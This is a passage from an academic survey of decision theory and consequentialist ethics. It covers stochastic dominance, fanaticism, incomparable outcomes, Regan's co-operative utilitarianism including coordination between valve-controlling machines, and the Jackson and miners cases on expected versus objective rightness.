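where *x* is measured from the centre and *r* sets the spread. He sets *r* at about 166.9 lives, which makes the agent 95 per cent sure that the background lies within 500 lives of the centre. Let the gamble save two lives with probability *p*, cost one with probability 0.5 and otherwise change nothing. It improves the chance of reaching *x* if

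*p* × [*F(x)* − *F(x* − 2*)*] > 0.5 × [*F(x* + 1*)* − *F(x)*].

Dividing both sides by *F(x)* gives

*p* × (1 − e^(−2/*r*)) > 0.5 × (e^(1/*r*) − 1),

or about *p* × 0.01191 > 0.5 × 0.00601. The gamble therefore passes when *p* is above about 0.2523. Closer to the centre and above it, the condition is easier to meet, so this is the threshold for dominance. The expected-value rule requires the gamble when *p* is above 0.25.

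The same calculation applies to Jill if she counts the total value in the world. Let *r* be 1,000 on a scale where John's cure is worth 100 more than his death. A then stochastically dominates B if the probability that John is of type 1 is below about 0.792, and B dominates A if it is above about 0.808. The expected-value rule switches from A to B at 0.8. At even odds, A dominates both B and C, so it is the only permissible drug.

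### Tiny probabilities of huge value

If the gamble could save 2,000 lives instead of two, the expected-value rule would require it when *p* is above 0.00025. In Tarsney's example, however, it becomes dominant only when *p* is above about 0.0030, twelve times as high. With a prize this large, a success almost guarantees that the total reaches any given level in the lower tail, even when the background alone would fall short. A larger prize would hardly help, because a gamble with probability *p* of success can never raise the chance of reaching a level by more than *p*. If the possible loss lowers that chance by more than *p* at some level, no prize is large enough to make the gamble dominant.

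Tarsney estimates this limit for an agent who must choose between saving *s* lives for certain and a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number. It is roughly *s* divided by the interquartile range of the background (the width of the middle half of its distribution). With 10 lives at stake and a range of 10⁹, the agent may decline any long shot with a probability below about 10⁻⁸. The limit also protects her from Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands her wallet and promises an ever larger reward. Once her credence in the promise falls below the limit, she is not obliged to pay, however large the reward.

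The limit depends on the shape and spread of the agent's uncertainty. Tarsney argues that the tails must be thick enough, because she has no evidence that would make one enormous total vastly more probable than the next one up, and because giving any credence to a thick-tailed distribution makes her overall distribution thick-tailed. He puts the interquartile range at 10⁹ lives or more, perhaps far more, because nobody knows how large the universe is or how many beings it contains.

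The larger the range, the more long shots the agent must accept. If the range were 10²⁰, she might have to give up saving 100 people for a long shot with little more than a one in 10¹⁸ chance of success. Tarsney accepts such results because he thinks the argument for avoiding dominated acts is stronger than anyone's intuitions about long shots. But it is odd that protection against extreme gambles should depend on how uncertain the agent is about distant galaxies.

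### Should distant galaxies matter?

To make this dependence less strange, Tarsney imagines Methuselah, the only conscious being who will ever exist. He can choose 100 happy years for certain, or a 0.1 chance of 1,500 happy years and otherwise none. Either choice seems reasonable. Tarsney then adds a box that, after the choice, will draw a number from a Laplace distribution with a spread of 10,000 and add that many happy years, or unhappy ones if the number is negative. The gamble now gives Methuselah a better chance of reaching any given total, including 100 years. The safe option no longer guarantees him 100 years, which was his reason for choosing it. Tarsney holds that a utilitarian who is equally uncertain about everyone else's welfare is in the same position.

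The example stops being persuasive if someone offers to open the box before Methuselah chooses. Whatever number he saw, the background would then be fixed, and he would be free to take the safe 100 years. So he must gamble now, even though no number he could learn would require him to. This violates Negative Reflection: if one lottery would not be better than another whatever the answer to some question, it is not better before the answer is known. Hayden Wilkinson's "Indology" argument raises the same kind of problem for people who resist long shots, with facts about ancient India in place of the box.

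Wilkinson uses his argument to defend fanaticism. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines fanaticism as the view that for every good outcome, some tiny chance of an enormous good is better, and for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of a disaster is worse. Russell finds neither Wilkinson's argument nor a related one by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas persuasive. He proves that stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection together imply that fanaticism is false.

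In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the game saves 2ⁿ lives if that happens on toss *n*. Each possible result adds 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Suppose there are two independent games and the first saves one extra life, so that it stochastically dominates the second. Once the first game has been played, it will have saved a finite number of lives, and anyone who maximises expected value would prefer the unplayed second game. The first game is therefore better overall but not better given any of its results. Fanatics who accept stochastic dominance thus violate Negative Reflection too, so they cannot use it against Tarsney.

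Another way to resist Tarsney is to insist that an independent background never matters. On this view, a form of separability, if *X* + *Z* is better than *Y* + *Z*, then *X* is better than *Y*. Together with stochastic dominance and the theorem of Pomatto and colleagues, separability implies the expected-value rule. Whenever *X* has a higher expected value than *Y*, there is some independent *Z* for which *X* + *Z* stochastically dominates *Y* + *Z* and is therefore better. By separability, *X* is then better than *Y*. An agent who accepts both stochastic dominance and separability must take the 10⁻³⁰ gamble.

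She also cannot apply separability to every lottery. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* surveys results showing that stochastic dominance and a limited version of separability together imply fanaticism, and that stochastic dominance contradicts the full version. On Tarsney's theory, things the agent cannot affect sometimes matter. This is not a decisive objection, because any theory that respects stochastic dominance has to allow it somewhere. However, expected-value theorists can confine it to lotteries like the St. Petersburg game, while Tarsney allows it in everyday choices.

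### When outcomes cannot be ranked

So far, every outcome has been better than, worse than or as good as every other. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) raised a problem for agents who cannot rank all outcomes. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* illustrates it with two holidays, one skiing in the Alps and one at the beach. The agent cannot rank them, and adding a dollar to either would not change that. There are two boxes, each containing a voucher for one of the holidays. A fair coin has determined which voucher is in which box, and one box also contains a dollar.

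| Act | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Take the box with the dollar | Skiing + $1 | Beach + $1 |
| Take the other box | Beach | Skiing |

However the coin landed, the agent cannot rank the contents of the two boxes. If she reasons state by state, she may take either. But both boxes give her an even chance of each holiday, and one also contains a dollar, so that box is better if she compares whole lotteries. Hare's "Take the Sugar" argues that she should take the box with the dollar.

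Critics reply that she already knows she would see no reason to prefer the box with the dollar if she learned how the coin had landed. But with full information she would not think that box worse either, so both ways of reasoning permit her to take it and disagree only about whether she may leave the dollar behind. Taking the dollar does not reduce her chance of either holiday, so it is hard to see what would justify leaving it. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also defends comparing lotteries in such cases, and *Hard Choices Made Harder* develops a further impossibility result for decision theories that allow unranked options.

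In *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, Russell shows with counterexamples that the usual definition of stochastic dominance fails when values are incommensurable. Suppose one act gives someone an even chance of the monk's life or the libertine's, which cannot be ranked, while another gives an even chance of death or a life better than both. Both acts have a 0.5 chance of an outcome at least as good as the monk's life, and the same is true for the libertine's, but only the second act can give the best life. The second act therefore dominates under the usual definition, even though it may kill someone who would certainly have had a life worth having under the first.

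On a better test, one lottery dominates another if their equally likely outcomes can be paired so that each outcome of the first is at least as good as its partner and at least one is better. The box with the dollar still passes, since skiing with a dollar is better than skiing without one, and the same is true of the beach. The gamble with death fails because every outcome that could be paired with death is better than it.

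Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, introduced a further constraint called negative dominance, under which one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. Taking the dollar satisfies this constraint. But Lederman shows that if an agent leaves enough outcomes unranked, negative dominance conflicts with the independence axiom, which let Jill replace certain relief with an equally good gamble. He develops a theory that keeps negative dominance and gives up independence.

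In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use negative dominance to argue against unranked values. Their other main premise is that one lottery is better overall than another if it gives some people stochastically dominant prospects and everyone else equally good ones. A case with four patients illustrates how the two principles can conflict.

| Treatment plan | Heads | Tails |
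|---|---|---|
| First | Ann 101, Ben 101, Cal 1, Dee 1 | Ann 1, Ben 1, Cal 101, Dee 101 |
| Second | Ann 100, Ben 0, Cal 100, Dee 0 | Ann 0, Ben 100, Cal 0, Dee 100 |

Under the first plan, each patient has an even chance of 101 or 1, and under the second an even chance of 100 or 0. The first plan is therefore stochastically dominant for all four patients, so it is better by the premise about groups. But whichever result of the first plan is compared with whichever result of the second, three patients do better under the first plan and one does worse by 99. If large losses to one person cannot be weighed against gains to others, no result of the first plan is better than any result of the second, so the first plan is not better by negative dominance.

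Tarsney and colleagues keep both principles and reject many forms of incompleteness. A defender of unranked values could instead give up negative dominance, which is most plausible when every outcome can be ranked on one scale. A consequentialist who adds up welfare avoids the problem, because she gets a total of 204 for every result of the first plan and 200 for every result of the second.

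## Where the three rules agree and where they diverge

For a table with finitely many acts and states, short proofs show which of the three rules can conflict and how badly. We write (100, 50) for an act worth 100 in the first state and 50 in the second.

### Certainty and clear winners

If the table has only one column, each act has a single value, which is both its actual and its expected value. One act dominates another exactly when its value is higher. All three rules therefore permit the acts with the highest value and exclude the rest. An agent who knows the state and what each act would lead to in it has no practical reason to care which rule is correct.

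The rules also agree when one act is strictly better than every alternative in every state. For example, an act with outcomes (90, 60) is strictly better in both states than acts with (70, 50) and (80, 10). The objective rule selects it because it has the best outcome whichever state obtains. It also has the highest expected value whatever the probabilities, because replacing every number in an average with a larger one raises the average. The dominance rule excludes the other acts because it dominates them. Errors in the probabilities cannot change this agreement, but a state missing from the table could.

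### Highest expected value and dominance

Suppose act *b* dominates act *a*. Then *b* is at least as good in every state and better in some state *t*. The difference between their expected values is

EV(*b*) − EV(*a*) = Σ *p(s)* × [*v(b, s)* − *v(a, s)*], summed over all the states.

No term in this sum is negative, and the term for *t* is positive if *t* has a probability above zero. In that case *b* has a higher expected value than *a*, so the expected value of *a* is not maximal. So if every state has a positive probability, no act with maximal expected value is dominated.

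Without that condition, the result fails. Suppose an agent can choose (100, 0) or (100, 50) and is certain of the first state. Both acts have an expected value of 100, so the expected-value rule permits either, even though (100, 50) dominates. A program that rounds tiny probabilities down to zero will produce ties like this. Discarding dominated acts first avoids the problem and never lowers the highest expected value available. A strictly dominated act can't tie for the highest expected value, because the dominating act is better in every state and at least one state must have a positive probability.

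The dominance rule can conflict with the objective rule over the same pair. If the first state obtains, both acts have the best actual outcome, so the objective rule permits (100, 0), but the dominance rule excludes it. An act with the best actual outcome is never strictly dominated, because a strictly dominating act would be better in every state, including the actual one.

The dominance rule also never excludes all the actually best acts, so an agent can discard dominated acts before she learns the state and still keep at least one that will turn out best. If *b* dominates an actually best act, *b* is at least as good in the actual state, so *b* is actually best too. If a third act dominates *b*, that act is also actually best, and so on. Dominance cannot cycle and there are finitely many acts, so this chain ends at an act that is both undominated and actually best.

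### Highest on average but never the best

The act with the highest expected value can be certain not to turn out best. Jill's drug A, for example, has values of (80, 80) across the two possible states, while its alternatives have values of (100, 0) and (0, 100). Such a case needs at least three acts, because if there were only two and one were worse in every state with a positive probability, it would also have the lower expected value.

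The expected-value rule still has a close connection to the objective rule. Call the gap between an act's value in a state and the best value available in that state its shortfall. The expected shortfall of act *a* is

Σ *p(s)* × *best(s)* − EV(*a*),

where *best(s)* is the highest value any act has in state *s*. The sum is the same for every act, so the act with the highest expected value has the lowest expected shortfall. Drug A always falls short by 20, while drug B falls short by either 0 or 100, which averages 50 at even odds.

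Someone who accepts the objective rule as the standard of right action could therefore have either of two aims. If she wants the best chance of doing the right act, she should prescribe B or C, because each has a 0.5 chance of being right and A has none. If she wants to come as close as possible to the best outcome on average, she should prescribe A. The second aim fits consequentialism better, since it depends on how much worse an outcome is as well as whether it is worse.

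### Undominated but best on no probabilities

Now suppose the safe act is worth only (40, 40), while the risky acts are still worth (100, 0) and (0, 100). The dominance rule permits the safe act, because neither risky act dominates it. But if the first state has probability *p*, the risky acts have expected values of 100*p* and 100(1 − *p*). These add up to 100, so the larger is always at least 50, and the expected-value rule excludes the safe act whatever *p* is. The objective rule also excludes it, because in each state one of the risky acts is worth 100.

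This undermines the defence that the dominance rule fails to exclude an act only when the agent's information also fails to exclude it. No information about the states could make (40, 40) the best act by expected value. A cautious agent might still choose it. For example, an agent who maximised the expected square root of value would prefer it at even odds, since √40 is about 6.3 and each risky act averages only 5. However, she would be rejecting the scale that the expected-value rule uses to calculate its average.

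### Mixtures

Allowing the agent to choose at random removes the mismatch. A mixture is a plan to pick among several acts with probabilities that do not depend on the state. If she tosses a fair coin between (100, 0) and (0, 100), her expected value is 50 in each state. The safe act yields only 40 in each, so the mixture strictly dominates it. Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, gives a similar example, in which an even mixture of (4, 1) and (1, 4) is worth 2.5 in each state and strictly dominates (2, 2).

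No mixture excludes drug A, which has a value of 80 in both states. The expected values of any mixture of the two risky drugs add up to 100 across the two states, so they can't both exceed 80.

The general result is the Wald–Pearce lemma. With finitely many acts and states, an act maximizes expected value under at least one assignment of probabilities to the states if and only if no mixture of acts strictly dominates it. Battigalli traces the idea to Abraham Wald's work on statistics in the 1940s, which David Pearce cited when he proved the result for games in 1984. *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* (2024) credits Pearce and Bernheim, working independently that year, with a related theorem about repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated strategies.

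One half of the lemma is easy to prove. If a mixture strictly dominates act *a*, it has a higher expected value than *a* on any probabilities. The mixture's expected value is a weighted average of the expected values of the acts in it, so at least one of those acts must also have a higher expected value than *a*. Act *a* therefore never maximizes expected value.

For the other half, suppose no mixture strictly dominates *a*, and imagine a contest in which one player chooses a mixture and tries to make its expected value exceed that of *a* by as much as possible. Her opponent chooses the probabilities of the states and tries to make the difference as small as possible. If he chooses second, he can always hold the difference to zero or less, because her mixture is no better than *a* in some state, and he can give that state a probability of one. John von Neumann's theorem on such contests implies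 that he can do just as well by choosing first. So there is a single set of probabilities on which the expected value of *a* is at least as high as that of any mixture.

The lemma is about strict dominance. It does not exclude (100, 0) when the alternative is (100, 50), because the two acts tie if the first state is certain. A companion result covers weak dominance, which the dominance rule uses. An act is best under some assignment of probabilities that gives every state a probability above zero if and only if no mixture weakly dominates the act.

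Unlike the original dominance rule, this repair requires the agent to know the chances of the coin, though not of the states, and to measure the gaps between outcomes. If she can only rank the acts within each column, she cannot distinguish (40, 40) from (80, 80), since each comes second in both states. So someone who adopted the dominance rule because she had no scale of value cannot use the repair.

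It also gives an expected-value maximiser no reason to toss coins. Battigalli proves that a mixture has maximal expected value only if every act it might select does too, so she can always do as well by choosing one of those acts outright. When a mixture dominates (40, 40), some other act has a higher expected value whatever her probabilities are, but she needs those probabilities to know which act it is.

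The following table collects these results. "May exclude" means that the rule excludes an act with that property in at least one case.

| Property of the act | Objective rule | Expected-value rule | Dominance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly best in every state | Requires it | Requires it | Requires it |
| Best in the actual state | Permits it | May exclude it: (100, 0) against (80, 80) at even odds | May exclude it: (100, 0) against (100, 50) |
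| Maximal expected value | May exclude it in every state: (80, 80) against (100, 0) and (0, 100) | Permits it | Permits it if every state has positive probability |
| Not dominated by any single act | May exclude it in every state: (40, 40) against (100, 0) and (0, 100) | May exclude it on all probabilities: (40, 40) against (100, 0) and (0, 100) | Permits it |
| Not strictly dominated by any mixture | May exclude it in every state: (80, 80) against (100, 0) and (0, 100) | Permits it on at least one set of probabilities | May exclude it: (100, 0) against (100, 50) |

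### Regan's two agents

When a state includes another agent's choice, the verdict on each agent's act depends on what the other does. The earlier case of the nurses with the two valves is a version of Whiff and Poof, from Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Each agent has a button, and neither can influence the other's choice.

| | Poof pushes | Poof refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
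| Whiff refrains | 0 | 6 |

As with the nurses, both agents satisfy the objective rule if both refrain, and the dominance rule permits either act. What the expected-value rule requires depends on the probability *q* that the other agent pushes. Pushing has an expected value of 10*q* and refraining has an expected value of 6(1 − *q*), so an agent should push if *q* is above 0.375.

The best joint pattern always satisfies the objective rule, because if one agent could improve the result by switching alone, the pattern would not be the best. Regan concludes that universal compliance with the rule is necessary for the best group result but does not guarantee it.

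It seems obvious that both should push, and some act utilitarians, including J. L. Mackie, have argued that rational agents of goodwill would. Regan agrees that pushing is the sensible choice, but he denies that the objective rule explains why. If Poof in fact refrains, the rule requires Whiff to refrain too, however unreasonable Poof is being.

An appeal to symmetry does not help either. It would make both agents push here, but Regan changes the values to 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. Agents who must act alike then get at most 3, although 4 is available. Smart suggested that in such cases each agent should randomise, using the probability that would be best if everyone used it. If each pushes with probability 0.8, independently of the other, the expected value is 0.64 × 3 + 0.32 × 4 = 3.2. Randomising helps because a shared plan changes both agents' probabilities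 at once, but it is still worse than assigning the two agents different acts, which gives 4.

Another suggestion is that Whiff, knowing nothing about Poof, should treat Poof's two acts as equally likely. In the original case, this gives pushing an expected value of 5 and refraining 3, so both push. Regan shows that this success depends on the particular values in the example. Suppose the value is 5 rather than 0 when Whiff alone pushes. At even odds, Whiff expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from refraining, so he pushes. Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from refraining, so he refrains. The result is worth 5, less than if neither had pushed.

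### Why judging acts is not enough

Regan argues that a theory can't guarantee both the best individual choices and the best group result if it assesses only agents' acts, which here means whether each agent pushes a button. Suppose a theory guarantees that anyone who satisfies it does the best they can, given what others do. If Poof refrains, the best Whiff can do is refrain. Whiff must have some way to comply, and compliance depends only on whether he pushes, so he complies by refraining. The same is true of Poof when Whiff refrains. Both therefore comply when both refrain, and the group gets 6 rather than 10.

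His own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, therefore also requires certain attitudes and beliefs. Each agent should be ready to take part in the best joint plan and find out which other agents are ready and well enough informed to join. She then works out how the remaining agents will behave, finds the co-operators' best plan given that behaviour, and does her part. If there is nobody to co-operate with, she does the act with the best consequences, as the objective rule requires.

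Two agents can both push without co-operating in Regan's sense. They might both be selfish and push only because each has mistaken where his own interest lies. They would still get 10, but only by luck. Co-operation requires each to aim at the shared result, to understand the situation and to know that the other does too. Regan thinks this takes only a few correct beliefs about each other's beliefs, not an endless series, as long as no false belief further along misleads anyone about what is going on.

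Jonathan Harrison had objected that Roy Harrod's earlier proposal of this kind was either circular or self-contradictory. Whether Whiff counts as a co-operator seems to depend on whether he has identified Poof as one, which depends on whether Poof has identified Whiff as one. Regan devotes much of the second half of his book to showing that the idea is consistent.

Hayward's *Doing Our "Best"?* raises a related problem for "team reasoning", where each agent does her part in the best plan for the group. Doing one's part is best only if enough others do theirs, so agents must co-ordinate on whether to use team reasoning, just as they had to co-ordinate on which act to choose. Hayward gives the example of Henry, who gives to charity instead of campaigning for political reform because he expects too few people to join him. His peers reason the same way, and their shared pessimism makes reform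 less likely.

### Machines from different makers

Suppose two companies separately build the machines that control the two valves. Unlike copies of one program, these machines are not guaranteed to make the same choice, so each can treat the other's choice as a state. Opening a valve corresponds to pushing a button, and the outcomes have the values in Regan's table.

If each machine follows the expected-value rule and estimates *q* from the other's record, their starting records can determine which outcome they settle on. Suppose each has opened its valve in 30 of 100 earlier cases. Opening then has an expected value of 3 and staying shut 4.2, so both stay shut, which lowers both estimates further. If each had opened its valve in 50 cases, opening would have an expected value of 5 and staying shut 3, so both would open and both estimates would rise. The two pairs of machines have the same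 values and follow the same rule, but one pair settles on an outcome worth 6 and the other on an outcome worth 10. An assessor who examined any one machine alone would find no fault in its choices.

The problem can get worse with more machines. Suppose each of 100 machines can do 1 unit of good alone, or join a project that produces 110 units if at least 70 take part. If all work alone, the total is 100, while if exactly 70 join, it is 110 + 30 = 140. If each machine assumes that each of the others has an independent 0.5 chance of joining, it will calculate only about a 3 in 100,000 chance that its own participation is decisive. Joining then adds about 0.004 units in expectation but gives up the 1 unit the machine could produce alone, so every machine works alone. Hayward makes the same point about Henry and his peers, and reports that some game theorists also object to even odds because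 the reasoning starts by giving each agent a 50 per cent chance of each act and ends by concluding that one act is certain.

Giving each participant an equal share of the credit, as Peter Singer and others have suggested, would not fix this. Regan imagines a project worth 110 units that needs 60 of 100 agents and already has 99 participants. The last agent would get credit for 1.1 units by joining, so it would join and add nothing, when it could have done 1 unit of useful work instead. If the project were worth 50 units and had 59 participants, the next agent would get credit for less than 1 unit by joining, so it would stay out, although joining would add 50 units.

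Communication can help if it changes what the machines do. Regan points out that a promise to push does not change what the objective rule requires, since both agents still comply with the rule if both break the promise. Mackie and Singer had argued, in reply to D. H. Hodgson, a critic of act utilitarianism, that if an agreement had even a slight effect on expectations, the effect would grow until both parties had adequate reason to keep it. Regan answers that they had not shown why there would be any effect at all. Makers can test whether a message has an effect on their machines. If machines that send a particular message then open their valves in 90 per cent of trials, a machine that receives it should expect 9 from opening and 0.6 from staying shut.

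Makers could also let one machine commit first. Suppose the first machine locks in its command to open, and the second can read that command before choosing. The second then knows that opening yields 10 and staying shut yields 0, so all three rules require it to open. If the first machine knows that the second will respond this way, it faces certainty too. Regan rejects this reasoning for Whiff and Poof because they choose at the same time and neither can respond to the other.

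Regan's remedy would suit machines that have to act simultaneously. Each could carry a certificate showing that it runs a shared protocol, under which it opens its valve whenever the other machine has the same certificate. If the other has none, it follows the rule it would have used without the protocol. This avoids Harrison's circle because a machine can check a certificate without first predicting the other's decision.

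It also partly answers Hayward. Suppose a maker is deciding whether to adopt the protocol. If the other maker has adopted it, adopting it too guarantees 10. If the other has not, the maker's machine behaves as it would have without the protocol. Adopting is at least as good in both states, and better in the first if the machines might otherwise have failed to open both valves. Adopting therefore dominates not adopting, although neither act at the valve dominates the other.

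That argument assumes that certificates are reliable and that adopting the protocol has no harmful side effects. If a certified machine might stay shut, opening in response could produce 0 instead of 6, so adopting would no longer dominate. Under the expected-value rule, a machine should still open if certified machines open more than 37.5 per cent of the time. Regan acknowledges that his theory's guarantee leaves out the side effects of the decision procedure. Here co-ordination raises the value from 6 to 10 at most, so if checking certificates delayed treatment and reduced its value by more than 4, leaving both valves shut would be better.

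## Whether a standard of right action must be usable by the agent

Jill can be certain that drug A is wrong by the objective rule, yet nearly everyone thinks she should prescribe it. Jackson took this as a reason to reject the rule. Defenders of the rule reply that a standard of right action can be correct even when the agent cannot apply it.

### Jackson's argument

Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, reconstructs the argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

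1. Jill should prescribe drug A.
2. If she should prescribe A, she has a moral obligation to prescribe it.
3. Under the objective rule she has no such obligation, because one of the other drugs would have a better outcome.
4. The objective rule is therefore false.

The argument is stronger because Jill knows that A is not the best drug. Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, discusses a simpler case in which she has only two pills and the patient will soon die if she does nothing. All her evidence indicates that one pill cures and the other kills, but the reverse is true. A defender of the objective rule can say that in this simpler case Jill tries to do the right thing and fails through no fault of her own. This defence isn't available in Jackson's case, because she deliberately gives up any chance of doing what is actually best when she prescribes A.

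The example is also a problem for the dominance rule. The rule permits B and C as well as A, so it cannot explain why Jill ought not to risk John's life.

### The miners

Derek Parfit devised a case with the same structure in 1988, and Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane drew wider attention to it in 2010. Ten miners are in one of two shafts, and nobody outside knows which. Floodwater is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block one, all the water will run into the other. If they block neither, both shafts will half fill and only the lowest miner will drown. The table gives the number of miners who survive.

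| Act | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

At even odds, blocking one shaft saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine. Four statements about the case all look true:

- The rescuers ought to block neither shaft.
- If the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block shaft A.
- If the miners are in shaft B, the rescuers ought to block shaft B.
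- The miners are in shaft A or in shaft B.

But the last three seem to entail that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, which contradicts the first. Kolodny and MacFarlane accept all four statements and reject the inference. They deny that modus ponens, the rule that "if P, then Q" and "P" together entail "Q", always holds for ordinary "if" statements. A defender of the objective rule can accept modus ponens and reject the first statement.

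Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, keeps the first statement and rejects the two conditionals. If the rescuers block shaft A without knowing where the miners are, he argues, they expose ten people to an irresponsible risk, and this is wrong even if the miners turn out to be there. He thinks the conditionals seem true because "ought" can also describe what it would be best to have happen, as in "this earthquake ought not to have happened". If the miners are in shaft A, the best thing that could happen is that the rescuers block it, but it doesn't follow that they ought to block it. An expected-value theorist can also accept a similar conditional, that if the rescuers learn that the miners are in shaft A, they ought to block it. This causes no contradiction, because the rescuers have not learned where the miners are.

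Andrić supports his view by contrasting Oedipus with the rescuers. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother while trying to avoid doing either, and when he learned the facts he judged that he had acted wrongly. The rescuers, Andrić thinks, would stand by their choice even after learning where the miners had been. He leaves open why the two cases differ, and the contrast may be less sharp than he suggests. Jill can later say that she should have prescribed B. Spelman adds that jurors who convicted a man on strong evidence and later learn that he was framed can likewise say that they should not have convicted him. Judgments made in hindsight therefore don't clearly favour either side.

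### Three replies to Jackson

Fred Feldman denies that Jill ought to prescribe A. In a case with the same structure, he insists that the doctor ought to give whichever drug would in fact be best. Mason disagrees but concedes that the example alone cannot refute this view, since it only appeals to an intuition that Feldman does not share.

Peter Graham, another defender of the objective rule, grants that Jill ought to prescribe A but says that doing so is wrong. On his view, an agent sometimes ought to do something she knows is wrong to avoid the risk of doing something much worse. This breaks the link between what Jill should do and what she is morally obligated to do. Mason replies by asking how Graham would compare wrong acts. Suppose an agent can either tell a lie or choose one of two other acts. One of these will kill someone and the other will do only good, but she cannot tell which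 is which. To conclude that she should lie, Graham needs to know how much worse a killing is than a lie. Mason thinks that if he has such a measure, it is just a measure of badness, and his view differs from hers only in wording. If he can only put the acts in order, he cannot say whether the risk of killing is worth taking.

Other objectivists say that Jill's choice of A is wrong but blameless. By the same reasoning, rescuers who save all ten miners by luck act rightly but deserve blame. Andrić objects that an agent deserves blame for an act only if she ought not to have done it. Since the rescuers would deserve blame for their gamble, they ought not to have taken it. He admits that this principle about blame is controversial, and an objectivist has to reject it.

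Spelman agrees that blame and wrongness go together, and argues that both depend on the agent's beliefs. He asks whether Jill, after learning that B was the cure, would say she had *violated a moral obligation* by prescribing A. It seems obvious that she would not. In his other example, Amanda sees smoke in a hotel, suspects danger and pulls the fire alarm. Someone has wired the alarm to a bomb, which kills several people, although the fire would have killed nobody. Amanda may say she should not have pulled the alarm, but not that she violated an obligation.

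This evidence is weaker than it looks, because "violated an obligation" sounds like an accusation. Perhaps Jill and Amanda would refuse to say it only because they are not to blame. Spelman also accepts that, on his own view, Hitler's order to commit genocide was permissible if Hitler believed it was best. This implication is a strong reason to think that wrongness does not depend entirely on the agent's beliefs.

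A third reply relies on the distinction between objective and subjective senses of "ought". On this view, Jill objectively ought to prescribe the cure and subjectively ought to prescribe A, so Jackson's example refutes neither claim. Fox agrees with Zimmerman that this leaves Jill without an answer she can act on. He adds that the phrase "all things considered" does not help, since it could also have two senses.

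The objection succeeds against someone who gives Jill both answers without saying which to act on. But those who distinguish two senses of "right" can add that the subjective sense is for making decisions and the objective sense is for describing what would have been best. Jill then has a single answer, which is to prescribe A. The remaining dispute is over which sense should be called "right".

### The conscientious doctor

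Zimmerman argues that moral obligation is not obligation in the objective sense. According to Smith, he identifies moral obligation with the kind of obligation that concerns a conscientious person, and holds that such a person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. A conscientious Jill would deliberately give John the safe drug. Zimmerman concludes that giving him the safe drug cannot be wrong, and that the objective rule, which implies that it is wrong, must be false.

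Smith makes two objections, the first of which concerns uncertainty about moral theory itself. Suppose Jill's evidence makes it 99.998 per cent likely that the objective rule is correct. She should still give John the safe drug, since the other drugs might kill him, even though she thinks doing so is almost certainly wrong. Zimmerman allows a conscientious person to *risk* acting wrongly in this way. It is then hard to see why she could not make the same choice if her confidence rose from 99.998 per cent to certainty.

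Smith's other objection uses Zimmerman's argument against his own view. Harry, a doctor, can leave his patient Renee's tremor untreated or give her one of two treatments. Any of the three options may cure her. If he does nothing, she may lose the use of her right foot. With one treatment she may lose the use of her left hand, and with the other the use of her right hand, which would be worse still. Harry does not know any of the probabilities. A reliable senior colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value, but does not say which treatment does.

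Smith thinks a conscientious Harry would do nothing rather than risk one of Renee's hands. But Harry knows that doing nothing is wrong by the expected-value rule. If Zimmerman's argument refutes the objective rule, it also refutes the expected-value rule and instead supports a rule requiring Harry to make the worst possible outcome as mild as he can. Smith does not accept that rule either, because someone could construct a similar case against it. She concludes that Zimmerman's argument is defective.

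Her figures show why the colleague could be right. He knows that without treatment Renee has a 90 per cent chance of losing the use of her foot, while the first treatment carries only about a 1 per cent risk to her left hand. The expected value of doing nothing is −24, and that of the first treatment is 7. Harry's cautious choice is therefore very likely to harm her, just as Jill's safe choice is certain to leave John with less than a full cure.

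Zimmerman answers that an agent ought to do whatever has the best prospects, whether or not she knows what that is. He calls this answer unhelpful. Feldman gives the same answer about actual outcomes in Jill's case. Mason accepts that an example like Harry's works against any version of the expected-value rule that uses the judgment of a reasonable agent, since a real agent may know that her own judgment falls short of that standard. She doesn't regard this as a refutation, because she never claimed that a standard must be usable by everyone it applies to.

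A theory could avoid Harry's problem by requiring each agent to do what she believes is right. But Mason points out that this does not help someone who wonders whether keeping a promise matters more than producing good consequences. He does not know what is right, so even a rule that everyone can follow may not help him decide.

### Goodness or the best outcome

Mason argues for the expected-value rule without relying on usability. She distinguishes caring about how much good an act does from caring only about whether it does the most good possible. A tennis player who knows that her safe strategy will win many points but lose the match should try a riskier one, because only winning counts. A consequentialist, however, cares about how much good an act does. John would be much better off partly cured than dead, so it would be irrational to risk his death for a chance of the best result.

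She gives the analogy of a company that uses software to choose investments and cares only about profit. Its directors would want a program that balanced gains against risks. They would not want one that acted only when it was sure of making the largest possible gain, or one that maximised its chance of picking the best investment, however much it might lose if it picked wrong.

Julia Driver, an objectivist, argues that what Jill ought to do given her evidence still depends on what would be objectively best. Mason denies this, saying that in prescribing drug A, Jill neither aims at the best outcome nor comes as close to it as possible. In one sense she does come as close as possible, since A falls short of the best outcome by the least on average. But this doesn't show that Driver is right, because Jill can rank the drugs by expected value without asking which would turn out best.

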